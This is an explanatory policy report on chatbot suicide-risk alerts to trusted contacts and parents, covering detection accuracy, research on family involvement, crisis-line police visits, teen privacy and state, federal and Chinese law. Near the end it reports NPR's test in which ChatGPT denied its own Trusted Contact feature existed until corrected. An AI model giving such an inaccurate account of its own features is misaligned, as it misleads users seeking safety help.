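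Hanson suggests that human reviewers could evaluate the cases that language models miss, but they can't do this if they see only flagged conversations. In the example with the better detector, a reviewer would have to look through the conversations of about 6,700 unflagged users, on average, to find one whom the software had missed. This would be impractical and a serious intrusion on the other users. A company could instead add invented conversations written by clinicians to its system and count how many the software flagged.

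### What "evidence-based" detection can mean

Oregon's chatbot law, like California's and several others, requires "evidence-based" methods without specifying which methods qualify. No company could comply with a strict reading that required it to predict who will attempt suicide, because the best evidence is that such prediction fails. Under England's guideline on self-harm, clinicians should not use risk categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment.

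A very lenient reading would accept any method that experts had helped to design. Anthropic's protocol comes close to this. It calls the company's approach evidence-based and says it draws on in-house expertise, outside consultation, established frameworks and best practices. It also says that the company regularly evaluates its detection systems. These are sensible practices, and the law may well require nothing more. But the protocol gives no figures for how many users the systems catch or wrongly flag, so a regulator could not tell from it whether they work.

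Clinicians commonly use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives them shared terms for how serious a patient's suicidal thoughts and behavior are. A company can label conversations with the scale's categories, but that wouldn't solve the problem of telling who is in danger. Evidence that the scale works when a clinician questions a patient doesn't show that software can fill it in from a chat about something else, such as a cover letter.

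The most useful reading lies between these two. It would count a method as evidence-based if the company had tested how well the method recognizes what users express, on conversations labeled by independent clinicians, and had published the results. Plain statements and indirect signs need separate scores, since a high score on plain statements can hide a poor one on indirect signs. The company should also report what share of flags would be right at the actual rate of suicidal talk. Almost any detector looks good on a test set in which half the conversations are suicidal, and even the worse one in the table would be right about 99% of the time it flagged someone in such a set.

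Companies can apply Oregon's reference to "intent" without having to infer it, as Hanson worries their software would, if the law means intent that a user expresses. The woman who has chosen a day has expressed intent and the woman who feels like a burden hasn't, and the company can tell this without predicting what either will do. Courts may read the word more broadly, and until one rules, a cautious company will probably flag too much.

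Any test would also have to cover the product people actually use. Cantor's team found large differences between an app and the API for the same model, so a companion app shouldn't be able to rely on the score of the company that supplies its model. Scores also go out of date quickly. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model by May 2026, and conversations with a new model may differ from those a detector was tested on.

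Saltz and Leibowicz report that clinicians, people who had been suicidal and staff from AI companies met at a workshop in March 2026 and broadly agreed that companies shouldn't just grade themselves by their own standards. Transluce plans to release its testing tools publicly by the end of 2026. A state could then require every provider to run the same tests and publish the results. But Transluce's tools measure what chatbots reply, so someone would still have to build a test of the software that decides when to send an alert.

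## Whether telling a relative or friend helps

Apparently no one has published a study of what happens to chatbot users after a company alerts someone they know. Trusted Contact is seven months old, and China's rule is less than five months old. For now, the evidence comes from comparisons with other programs, mostly run by hospitals, and from what happens when helplines and schools involve other people.

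When OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, it cited expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. But being close to a sister for years is different from having her get a text at one in the morning. Researchers have tested programs that fall somewhere between the two, all of which involve more than a single message.

### Teenagers who named their own supporters

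The closest comparison is the Youth-Nominated Support Team, an American program for teenagers leaving psychiatric hospitals. Between 2002 and 2005, researchers enrolled 448 patients aged 13 to 17 who had recently attempted suicide or had serious suicidal thoughts. Everyone got the usual treatment. About half, chosen at random, also named adults they wanted support from. They named an average of 3.4 adults each, chosen from relatives, school staff and people in their community.

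CrimeSolutions' *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II (YST-II)* describes what those adults did. Each attended a session of about an hour on the teenager's illness and treatment, the warning signs of suicide, emergency services, and how to talk with a troubled adolescent. The program urged them to contact the teenager every week, and for three months a mental health professional phoned them weekly to see how it was going.

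After a year, teenagers in the program did not differ significantly from those who had received only the usual treatment in suicidal thoughts, depression, hopelessness or daily functioning. *A Further Look at Therapeutic Interventions for Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm*, a review of trials with adolescents, reports no significant effect on suicide attempts either. *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents* (King, Arango and colleagues, 2019) reports a search of national death records 11 to 14 years after the teenagers had entered the hospital. Thirteen of the 225 who had received only the usual treatment had died, compared with two of the 223 in the program. The death rate without the program was 6.6 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 29.

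There are good reasons to be careful with this result, which would be remarkable for a few months of phone calls. The count covers deaths from all causes. The difference held for suicides and drug deaths together but was not statistically significant for suicides alone. The researchers had also not originally planned to test mortality, so the finding could be a false positive, as the *Youth-Nominated Support Team Version II Evidence Summary* warns. *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm*, which pooled 24 trials of various therapies, found no overall effect on deaths. No one knows how the program would have saved lives. Teenagers in it attended more therapy sessions in the first year (26 versus 22.5). Some of the adults may also have stayed involved long after the calls stopped, but that is a guess.

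Even if the benefit is real, Trusted Contact gives the person it alerts little of what these adults had. They knew about the danger beforehand and could consult a professional every week. The program's staff also worked with the family on how to approach the people the teenager had named, so someone had a chance to notice if the teenager had chosen badly. In the invented conversation, the woman's sister gets only a few sentences from OpenAI and a link to advice.

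### Plans, phone calls and letters

The evidence for safety plans is stronger, at least when someone phones the patient afterwards. Stanley and colleagues (2018) compared 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for American veterans. At five of the departments, staff helped patients write a plan and phoned them after they went home. Over six months, 3% of those patients showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3% at the other four. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the departments may have differed in other ways.

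A newer trial did assign people at random. Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, recruited 800 people in two American jails who had recently attempted suicide or intended to, and followed the 655 who were released. People in the safety planning group wrote a plan with a clinician, who then tried to call them at least four times over six months. They had 42% fewer suicide events, which include attempts, preparations and hospital stays, than the standard care group. About the same share of each group had no event, 45% with the plan and 47% without. The clearest difference was in the share of people who had ten or more events, which was 3.5% with the plan and 8.6% without. The plan seems to have reduced repeated crises more than it prevented a first one, which matters for a chatbot user who returns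 to the same thoughts every few weeks.

These calls went to the person in danger. ED-SAFE, a study of nearly 1,400 suicidal patients in eight emergency departments, comes closer to testing an alert, because staff also phoned a relative or friend if the patient could name one. NIMH's *Emergency Departments Could Play Significant Role in Reducing Suicide Attempts* (2017) reports 30% fewer suicide attempts over the following year than under standard care. The study tested the calls together with screening and safety planning, so it is unknown how much involving relatives or friends helped.

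Some programs do little more than send messages. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Jerome Motto wrote to former patients who had dropped out of care, with lines such as "We hope things are going well for you". The letters asked for nothing in return, and fewer of the people who received them died by suicide, according to The Mental Elf's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*. Later trials of these "caring contacts" have been less impressive. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, by Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, combined six trials with 6,218 people and found fewer suicide attempts after one year, but the results for suicide deaths were compatible with either benefit or harm.

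*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) is the newest review of brief help after a suicide attempt. Across 23 trials, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with a brief intervention, such as a few therapy sessions or a series of calls. Adjusting for small negative trials that may never have been published cut the reduction to 16%, which was not statistically significant, though the researchers consider that adjustment unreliable here. They give no separate estimate for letters and calls, the interventions most like an alert.

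The table compares the contact in several of these programs with a Trusted Contact alert.

| Program | Who hears from the staff | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Youth-Nominated Support Team | Several adults the teenager chose | One session, then weekly calls for three months |
| Safety planning after jail | The person in danger | One session, then up to eight calls over six months |
| *Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention* | The person in danger | 13 e-mails over two years |
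| Trusted Contact | One adult the user chose | One short message about the crisis |

In the e-mail trial of 1,318 patients, ten people who got the e-mails died, as did 14 of the rest. That is too few deaths to show whether the e-mails made a difference. If thirteen friendly messages over two years have no clear effect on deaths, one worrying message to somebody else will probably not have a large effect by itself. Any benefit would have to come from what the sister does next.

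### What a relative can do at home

Among the better reasons to tell a relative in the same house is that they can put dangerous things out of reach, which a chatbot cannot do. According to *Impact of cable lock distribution on firearm securement*, 82% of the guns used in suicides by American children belonged to someone in the family, and locking up guns and ammunition is associated with almost 80% lower odds of a firearm suicide. Families who lock up their guns may also be more careful in other ways, so the locks may not explain the whole difference.

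Families respond to practical advice. For *Lethal Means Counseling for Parents of Youth Seeking Emergency Care for Suicidality* (2016), Runyan, Becker and colleagues trained 16 clinicians at a children's hospital to talk with parents about securing medicines and guns. Of the parents they reached later, about three quarters said all the medicines at home were now locked up, compared with fewer than one in ten at the time of the visit. The study had no comparison group, and parents may have told interviewers what the interviewers wanted to hear. In a randomized trial described in *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, counseling worked better when the hospital also gave parents a gun lock. That trial also relied on what parents reported, a week later.

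Both programs gave parents a specific task and someone to explain it. If an alert only asks the sister to check in, she has to think of this task herself, and if she lives in another city, she may have to ask a neighbor to help. OpenAI could add a sentence suggesting that she ask about anything dangerous in the house and offer to look after it for a while, without revealing anything more about the conversation.

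### When the person told reacts badly

Some people respond unkindly to such news. A sister may be angry that she had to hear it from a company, or may treat the woman as a burden, which is what the woman feared. Frey, Hans and Cerel (2016) surveyed 74 people who had survived a suicide attempt and found that their families' reactions helped explain the link between telling relatives and later depression. People whose families had reacted well tended to be less depressed. The survey can't show which came first, since a depressed person may remember a reaction as colder than it was. Still, it is a reason to think that whether disclosure helps depends on how the listener responds.

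In an abusive home, a bad reaction from the person told can be dangerous. Letting the user choose the contact doesn't protect her if her abuser is watching her choose. A clinician who helps write a safety plan can ask to see the patient alone.

### When an alert leads to the police

Suppose the sister can't reach the woman and calls 988 for advice. The operator may decide that someone has to go to the house. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) has the best figures on how often this happens. Its publisher, Vibrant Emotional Health, runs the 988 line for the federal government.

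Emergency services went out on about 2% of nearly two million calls between late 2019 and 2023. Counselors judged 66,209 of the calls to involve imminent risk. In a quarter of those, the caller agreed to a visit. In another 24.8%, or roughly one in 120 of all calls, the counselor sent help without consent. In a further 8%, responders could not find the person.

Some critics of psychiatry, including the magazine Mad in America, would calculate the rate only among callers who wanted to discuss suicidal feelings, who made up 20% of callers in older data. If all the visits went to people in that group, the rate among them would be about 10%, and some of those visits would be voluntary. The one-in-four figure would matter most to the woman who has chosen a day, because a counselor may well put her in the group it covers.

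A smaller study that Drapeau summarizes may be more relevant to alerts. It looked at 172 calls from people worried about somebody else. When the danger seemed imminent, the caller or the counselor contacted emergency services in 58% of cases. Callers did so in about a third of cases and counselors in about a quarter. The high figure is understandable, because a counselor who can't speak to the person at risk has less chance to calm them or agree on a plan. It also means that a company that alerts a relative instead of calling the police can still set off a police visit. OpenAI should tell users this when they sign up.

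These visits can go badly. Leigh, Latty and colleagues (2024), in *The Problem With 988*, drew on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through mental health crises. They describe police violence, forced hospital stays and lasting psychological harm after visits people had not agreed to, and argue that Black, LGBTQ+, disabled and poor people face the greatest danger. The report is a work of advocacy, partly funded by Trans Lifeline, a helpline, and it can't show how common such outcomes are. Leigh and colleagues asked federal officials and several hotlines for figures on how often interventions happen and how they end, but mostly got nothing.

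Failing to send help can also do harm. When researchers listened in on American crisis lines in 2003 and 2004, they heard 33 calls from people whose suicide attempt was already under way, and counselors sent help in only six. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counselors started no rescue. That finding led to the present rules, which require 988 counselors to call the emergency services as a last resort. It is hard to object to sending emergency services to somebody who has taken an overdose and stopped answering, and most of the dispute is about people who are still talking.

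### Whether people stop confiding

Opponents of alerts fear that people will hide suicidal thoughts if someone else may hear of them. An experiment with teenagers gives this some support. Ford and colleagues (1997) had 562 pupils at three California high schools listen to a recording of a doctor's visit. Some heard the doctor promise complete confidentiality, others heard a promise with exceptions, and a third group heard no mention of it. Of the pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would talk to such a doctor about sensitive matters such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. Pupils were more willing to return to the doctor who promised complete confidentiality (72%) than to the one who explained the limits (62%), but only 53% would return to the doctor who didn't mention confidentiality.

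The pupils were imagining a visit, and few of them were in crisis. But the last two numbers suggest that a company loses less trust by explaining when it will alert someone else than by leaving users to guess.

Adults in therapy say much the same. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists why they did. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalized against their will. Shame was the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization became smaller or easier to control. The study included only clients who had hidden such thoughts, so it doesn't show how many clients do. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, cited by Drapeau, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police and 40% that it would lead to forced hospitalization.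 Those fears are far out of proportion to the 2% figure, but they can keep people silent even if they are inaccurate.

A text to a sister the user has chosen is much milder than a hospital stay, so it should deter fewer people, provided they believe the text won't lead to anything more. The 58% figure gives them some reason to doubt that it won't.

Suppose that alerts lead one in ten people who would have told a chatbot about a suicide plan to keep it to themselves. That person loses whatever good the conversation would have done, including the crisis referral. For alerts to be worthwhile overall, they would have to help the other nine, on average, at least one ninth as much as the conversation would have helped the person who stayed silent. That is a low bar if chatbots do suicidal users little good, but it rises if they reply well. This calculation also treats all ten people alike, when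 the one who stays silent may be in the most danger or have the worst family.

A mandatory alert gives every user a reason to hold back what they tell the chatbot, but an opt-in alert gives that reason only to users who have named someone to contact.

### What schools have found

American schools have used something like mandatory alerts for years. Companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian sell software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices, and warns staff about signs of self-harm. Staff may then speak to the pupil, call the parents or, outside school hours, ask the police to visit.

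Ayer and colleagues (2023) at the RAND Corporation interviewed school staff who believed the software had led them to pupils they would otherwise have missed. The researchers took these accounts seriously but found little evidence on how accurate the programs are or whether they prevent suicides. Many alerts waste people's time. A 2025 Associated Press investigation found that officials in Lawrence, Kansas, judged almost two thirds of about 1,200 alerts over ten months to be of no concern.

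In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit critical of software that monitors pupils, nearly six in ten pupils agreed that monitoring kept them from sharing their true thoughts or ideas online. The question covered everything they write online, and they may treat suicidal thoughts differently. In the center's 2022 survey, 29% of LGBTQ+ pupils said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. In some families, being outed would make home less safe for a teenager who was already struggling.

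School alerts have a large advantage over a chatbot company's because a counselor who already knows the pupil can find her in class the next morning, ask what she meant, and ask again a week later. If the software works as well as the staff believe, those conversations are surely part of the reason.

### When an alert is likelier to help

This evidence favors alerts that resemble the better programs. The user should pick the contact, since a company can't tell a kind husband from a violent one. The teenagers in the support team trial also chose their adults, but the trial compared this with no program, so it doesn't show that chosen adults help more than assigned relatives would.

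Preparation probably also matters. The adults in the trial attended an hour's session before they started, and a clinician told the parents at the children's hospital what to lock away. When contacts accept, OpenAI could offer them a short course where they practice asking about suicide and deciding when to call for help. It could also give them a way to reach a counselor on the night of an alert. China's rule doesn't ensure that contacts even know they have been named.

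Users should know in advance when a company may alert someone and what might follow. In Ford's study, pupils trusted a doctor who stated the limits of confidentiality more than one who said nothing about it. A warning also lets a user phone her sister before the alert goes out. Some people will use the warning to hide or to leave. Even so, companies should not alert contacts secretly, because users would soon find out and everyone would then have to wonder whether someone was being told about their conversations.

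Follow-up has the best evidence and is what current designs most lack. *Interventions for self-harm and suicidality in paediatric emergency departments*, a 2025 review of earlier reviews, found that the more effective approaches tended to include follow-up contact, work with the family and a safety plan. One of those reviews found that a first call within seven days worked best. Even these programs did more to get young people into treatment than to prevent attempts. OpenAI could write to the sister two days after an alert to ask whether she had reached the woman and whether either of them needed help finding care. It could also have ChatGPT ask the woman how she is, if she has agreed beforehand.

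A company could test whether follow-up helps without withholding an alert from anyone. It could send the usual message to every contact, add the follow-up for a random half, and ask users who had agreed to take part about suicide attempts over the next three months. The trial would need about 7,000 alerted users to have a good chance of detecting a difference if 5.4% would otherwise attempt suicide, as among the high-risk outpatients in Simon's study, and follow-up lowered the odds by 28%, as in Homan and colleagues' main estimate. A company with a billion users might be able to recruit that many, though few hospitals could.

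## Whether teenagers should be treated differently from adults

Many people who oppose alerts about adults accept them for minors. OpenAI was alerting parents seven months before it let adults name someone to be alerted. California asks companies only to refer adult users to crisis services, but its law on children mentions notifying parents.

Parents have to look after their children and get them medical care, and they can lose custody for ignoring a serious danger. The sister in the invented conversation has no such duty toward the woman. Parents can hardly protect a child from suicide if only a software company knows about the danger.

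Consent also works differently for teenagers. Trusted Contact relies on an adult's right to decide who may know about her suicidal thoughts. A 13-year-old usually can't make a binding contract or agree to most medical treatment alone, so her parents already make many decisions for her. If she doesn't want a company to tell her mother, her refusal carries less weight than an adult's would, though it should count for more as she gets older.

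Teenagers also tend to act more impulsively than adults, and some attempts follow the decision within minutes. An alert that waits for a reviewer could arrive after such an attempt, so impulsiveness is a weaker reason for alerts than it may seem. But suicidal thoughts often return, and a parent who has been alerted can lock up the medicines and guns in the house before they do.

### When a parent is the wrong person to tell

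These arguments assume that the parent will help. Some parents hit their children, and others would treat a suicidal daughter as disobedient. Keeping an alert short also protects a teenager's privacy less than an adult's. The woman's sister can't easily read her conversations, but a father who gets an alert can take his daughter's phone and read everything she wrote, including what she wrote about him.

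Alerting parents carries a particular risk for gay and transgender teenagers. Even an alert that doesn't mention sexuality or gender identity can out them, because parents will probably ask why their child wants to die. A boy who has come out only to a chatbot would then have to lie or come out to his parents during a crisis. Some families would respond lovingly, but others might throw him out.

Older teenagers also have a claim to confidential care, which many laws recognize. In California, a minor aged 12 or older can consent to outpatient counseling if the professional thinks she is mature enough. The professional must involve a parent unless, after talking with the minor, the professional decides that this would be inappropriate. Washington State lets minors consent to outpatient mental health treatment at 13. In England, people can consent to medical treatment at 16, and younger children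 can if they understand the treatment well enough. When an American minor lawfully consents to her own care, the federal medical privacy rule mostly leaves it to state law whether her parents can see the record.

These laws don't bind chatbot companies, and they don't guarantee secrecy when a patient's life is in danger. A therapist who learns that a 16-year-old has chosen a day to die will usually tell someone. But the laws do recognize that some teenagers won't ask for help if their parents must know, and that a parent is sometimes the wrong person to involve. California leaves the decision about involving a parent to a professional who has talked with the child. A chatbot company would have only its reviewers to make that decision, and they haven't talked with the child.

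### OpenAI's alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced its alerts on September 29, 2025, five weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued. A parent or a teenager can invite the other to link their ChatGPT accounts, and the other has to accept. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time.

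Linking turns the alerts on by default, and the parent can opt out. The system may need a few hours before it can send one. Because the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers were using new accounts, that delay might explain why some alerts never arrived, but it would explain all the missing alerts only if the testers began testing almost immediately.

When software detects possible self-harm, specially trained reviewers read the case before OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may include advice. It contains nothing from the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't give parents a transcript. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm but thought this better than staying silent.

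The alerts cover more than Trusted Contact does. Reviewers also look for behavior linked to disordered eating, though not in ChatGPT's separate Work and Codex tools. In July 2026 OpenAI added an alert for when it bans a teenager's account over violent activity, and said the alert wasn't meant to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. It is gradually adding notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account because of possible violence. But the current list doesn't mention mania or psychosis, so the alerts may no longer cover a manic teenager.

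An adult with a trusted contact gets a warning before anyone reviews her case. OpenAI describes no such warning for teenagers, so a teenager might learn about the alert only when a parent comes to talk to her. She would then lose the chance to tell her parents herself, and the chance to speak first is one of the better features of the adult design. Skipping the warning may be justified if a teenager could act on it before her parents see the alert, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument publicly.

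A parent may also be asleep or have changed phone numbers. When the alerts began, OpenAI was still working out when to call the emergency services if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and it couldn't reach a parent. It doesn't seem to have announced a decision since. Its help page tells parents to call the emergency services, which doesn't help if they never see the alert.

A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts. OpenAI then tells the parent that the accounts were unlinked, but not why. This notice may help a caring parent realize that something is wrong. But it also means that a teenager with a violent parent can't unlink safely, because the parent may demand an explanation.

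### How ChatGPT decides who is a teenager

Many teenagers give a false age online, so OpenAI also estimates users' ages. The company says its estimate takes into account the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and when the user tends to be active. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings.

A mistaken guess about a user's age doesn't by itself cause an alert, because the user must also have linked a parent's account. But an adult mistaken for a teenager gets less graphic content and no romantic or violent roleplay. She probably can't use Trusted Contact either, since OpenAI offers it only to adults. If the system took the woman in the invented conversation for a 16-year-old, OpenAI might have neither a parent nor her sister to alert.

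An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can correct the error by verifying her age, usually with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI says the change can take up to an hour after verification. This is a small inconvenience if she wants help with a spreadsheet, but a bigger problem if she came to ChatGPT because she didn't want to identify herself.

Where adults greatly outnumber teenagers, even a fairly accurate system for identifying teenagers will misjudge many adults. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and that the system recognizes 90 of them but also mistakes 5% of the 900 adults for teenagers. It would apply teenage settings to 135 people, and 45 of them, or a third, would be adults. Applying teenage settings in doubtful cases means missing fewer teenagers but misjudging even more adults.

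The link between a teenager's account and a parent's ends when ChatGPT identifies the user as an adult, which may not happen on her eighteenth birthday. Until then, OpenAI could alert an 18-year-old's parents about something she had a right to keep from them. She can verify her age or unlink the accounts, but first she has to realize that they are still linked.

The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. If ChatGPT wrongly classifies a 16-year-old linked to a parent's account as an adult, it removes the link and the alerts stop. ChatGPT notifies the parent, who may be able to send a new invitation, but the teenager has to accept it. The teenager can also use age verification to return to the teenage version, but one who is hiding suicidal thoughts has little reason to do so.

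### What Meta, Character.AI and Google do

Meta's approach is closest to OpenAI's. In 2026 it announced alerts for parents whose teenagers show signs of distress in conversations with Meta AI. Meta's tools for parents generally require a parent to supervise the teenager's account, so these alerts presumably do too. Meta also plans to contact the emergency services, which could matter when no parent answers.

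Meta may also tell parents more than OpenAI does when there is no crisis. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of what became Adam's Law, reports that Meta's parental controls include summaries of teenagers' chats. OpenAI doesn't routinely tell parents what a teenager discusses. Summaries might help a parent notice trouble before a crisis, but they could also reveal that a boy keeps asking about being gay, even though he is in no danger that would justify telling his parents.

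Character.AI has avoided the question of when to alert parents by barring people under 18 from its chatbots. It announced this in October 2025, after several lawsuits, including the Florida mother's. The ban protects teenagers from conversations that the company couldn't make safe enough, but the company will treat a 15-year-old who gets past the age check as an adult. If she becomes suicidal, it will probably give her a helpline number without contacting her parents.

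According to the committee's analysis, Google has strengthened its content rules for teenagers who use Gemini and teaches new users about responsible use. But it doesn't appear to alert parents when a teenager seems suicidal, so she gets a referral, much as an adult would.

### What the law requires

California came close to making alerts to parents compulsory. As it stood in April 2026, AB 2023 would have required a company to notify a linked parent within 24 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). The June version of SB 1119, the parallel bill, shortened the deadline to 12 hours. Both bills included severe emotional harm and financial harm, so companies might have had to alert parents about problems far less urgent than suicide. A 12-hour deadline would also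 have been too long for a child who intended to die by suicide that night.

The final law is narrower. Its rule on alerts covers only imminent danger, and a company may connect the child directly to a helpline instead. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the parental notice provision applies only if notifying the parent doesn't risk serious harm to the child. The company must tell the child that it is notifying the parent, and must explain to children with linked accounts beforehand that this may happen.

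*A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release from the legislators who wrote the bill, lists "provisions requiring notice to a parent" among the law's protections but doesn't mention the helpline alternative. OpenAI supported the bill. For linked accounts, it seems to require little that ChatGPT doesn't already do, apart from telling the child about the alert. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. AB 2023 was no longer needed and stalled.

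The law's separate duty to notify a parent after a death or serious self-harm has no exception for a parent who may be dangerous. This could put a child at risk if she survives and goes home to a parent she fears. Because the law requires notice to "a parent," the company could notify the other parent instead, if there is one it can reach. The company must also keep the relevant records for at least three years.

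California's law also treats 16- and 17-year-olds differently from younger children in some ways, but not in its rules on alerts. It requires parental controls to include a way to block the chatbot completely only for children under 16, and its rules on remembering earlier conversations are looser from age 16. The legislature could have done the same for alerts, for example by requiring companies to ask a 17-year-old which parent to tell.

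Companies can decide who is a child by using an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store. This is less intrusive than studying how a user writes or when she is awake, but the bracket can be wrong if a family shares a tablet. Alternatively, companies can give every user the child protections. An adult would then face a default limit of two hours a day until the company knew she wasn't a child.

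Companies that break the law risk penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones. Families can sue for actual harm. The law doesn't require anything that federal law forbids, so the Stored Communications Act could still limit these alerts. A teenager who accepts a link after a clear explanation has arguably consented to the alert, though a court might ask whether a 13-year-old's consent is enough.

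No state law now in force seems to require chatbot companies to alert parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes laws that require disclosures, limits on sexual content and help in a crisis, but mentions no such alert. The April text of Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) would give parents tools to manage a child's settings and require referral to a crisis service other than a law enforcement agency. It also calls for "escalation procedures" in severe or repeated cases, but does not specify whether these must involve a parent.

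The CHAT Act, a federal bill that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would require companion chatbot companies to verify ages, link each minor's account to a parent's and immediately inform the parent of any interaction involving suicidal ideation. That could include a passing wish not to wake up, and the bill doesn't require a person to check the conversation first. Many teenagers would soon learn which words alert a parent. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and doesn't appear to have become law. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

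The GUARD Act has made more progress. MultiState reported in May 2026 that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors instead of requiring alerts about them. MultiState notes that the act might also override state laws, even though the Trump administration has asked Congress to leave state child safety laws alone.

China requires the most. According to Latham & Watkins, Article 14 of its Measures requires companies to give parents controls that let them receive safety alerts, see summaries of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use human-like services. The safety alerts are in addition to the duty in Article 13, so a parent may hear about a problem well before it becomes an emergency, but a child who wants to talk about her parents has little privacy.

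### A 16-year-old who is afraid of her father

Suppose a 16-year-old writes that her father hits her, that she can't stand living with him and that she has chosen a day to die. She linked her ChatGPT account to his a year ago because he told her to. The table shows how each design would probably respond if he were also the parent linked to her accounts on other services.

| Design | What happens | Can she name another adult? |
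|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's parental alerts | Reviewers may alert her father | No, but she could link to her mother instead |
| Meta's parental alerts | Meta probably alerts the parent supervising her account | Apparently not |
| Character.AI | She isn't allowed to use the chatbot | No |
| Google's Gemini | She sees ways to reach a helpline | No |
| California's SB 1119 | The company must offer her a helpline connection if telling her father risks serious harm | No |
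| China's Measures | The company must contact her guardian or emergency contact | Possibly, if another adult is her emergency contact |
| CHAT Act, as introduced | The company immediately tells the parent on her account | No |

When a suicidal girl has an abusive father, supporters of alerting him can argue that she may die if nobody acts, and that even a bad father may take her to a hospital. Opponents can answer that he may beat her for what she wrote to the chatbot, and that she will never ask for help again. Both could be right. If companies always had to alert a parent, they would have to treat her the same way as a girl whose father would rush to help.

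Suppose a teenager's account is linked to her father's, and he is violent. A reviewer can take the violence into account if the conversation mentions it. OpenAI doesn't publish an exception for abusive parents, though its reviewers might well decide not to send the alert. They might not know about the abuse if she described it weeks earlier in another chat. She could link her account to her mother's instead, but she would have to unlink her father first, and he would then know that she had done something. If he controls the household, alerting her mother may not be safer.

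California's design is better for her because the company is expected to consider whether the notice is dangerous and has another way to respond. But it can leave her with a helpline she may not call. A company worried about her life could also contact a child protection agency. The emergency exception in the US Stored Communications Act would probably allow this, since such an agency is a governmental body. The agency might not arrive that night, and an investigation could disrupt her life, but the agency, unlike her father, has a legal duty to consider her safety.

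None of the American designs lets her choose an aunt, a grandmother or a school counselor, though teenagers in the support team trial could name school staff. OpenAI has built that option for adults and could adapt it for teenagers. Reviewers could then call the second contact when the parent is the problem or doesn't answer the phone. A school counselor would usually have to report the abuse, and the girl should know this before she chooses one.

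Someone would still have to approve the second adult. If her father has a veto, he can refuse anyone who might believe her. If nobody checks, a man who is grooming a teenager could get himself named and learn when she is most vulnerable. OpenAI could start with staff her school has already vetted and let her add one of them without telling her father.

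## Which users opt-in, default and mandatory designs reach

OpenAI can alert a teenager's parent once their accounts are linked. For an adult, it needs the name of someone willing to be alerted, so which adults it can help this way depends largely on when it asks for a name and whether the user can refuse. The table compares five ways of asking adults.

| Design | Who has a contact | Who is left out | What consent means |
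|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in in the settings | People who hear of the feature, look for it and find a willing contact | People who never hear of it, put it off or can't face asking | A deliberate choice, usually made while well |
| Question at sign-up | Also some people who would never open the settings | People who skip it, and existing users unless the company asks them too | A real choice if declining is easy, though perhaps a hasty one |
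| Question during distress | Some people who now see why they might want a contact | People who refuse, and those whose distress the software misses | A choice made under pressure, perhaps too late for that night |
| On by default, with an exit | People who leave the setting alone and have a usable contact | People who opt out or have no usable contact | Perhaps only that the user didn't object |
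| Required by law | People who register a real contact | People who give a false contact, have nobody to name or go elsewhere | Little, since refusing means giving up the service |

OpenAI's Trusted Contact is in the settings, and ChatGPT may also suggest it to a user in distress. China's rule is the main example of a legal requirement. No large chatbot company seems to ask every adult at sign-up or to turn alerts on by default.

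### NPR's search for the feature

Four months after the launch, NPR's Rhitu Chatterjee tried to find out how ChatGPT tells people about Trusted Contact. She had never seen a notice about it, and neither had her editor or several other ChatGPT users they asked. Her colleague Megan Lim then opened a new account. ChatGPT asked Lim to choose a voice but didn't mention the feature. When Lim asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app, and it corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted that the feature was ChatGPT's own.

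Lim was apparently speaking to ChatGPT, and Trusted Contact doesn't work in voice mode, which may partly explain the denial. But OpenAI's help page encourages users to ask ChatGPT how to manage a contact, and someone who asks aloud could easily conclude that the feature doesn't exist. NPR's test shows that people can join ChatGPT, or use it regularly, without hearing of the feature. NPR tried only one new account and asked a handful of existing users, so the test can't show that ChatGPT never tells anyone about it.

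OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported "encouraging engagement" from families with its parental controls. Neither phrase indicates the share of users reached.

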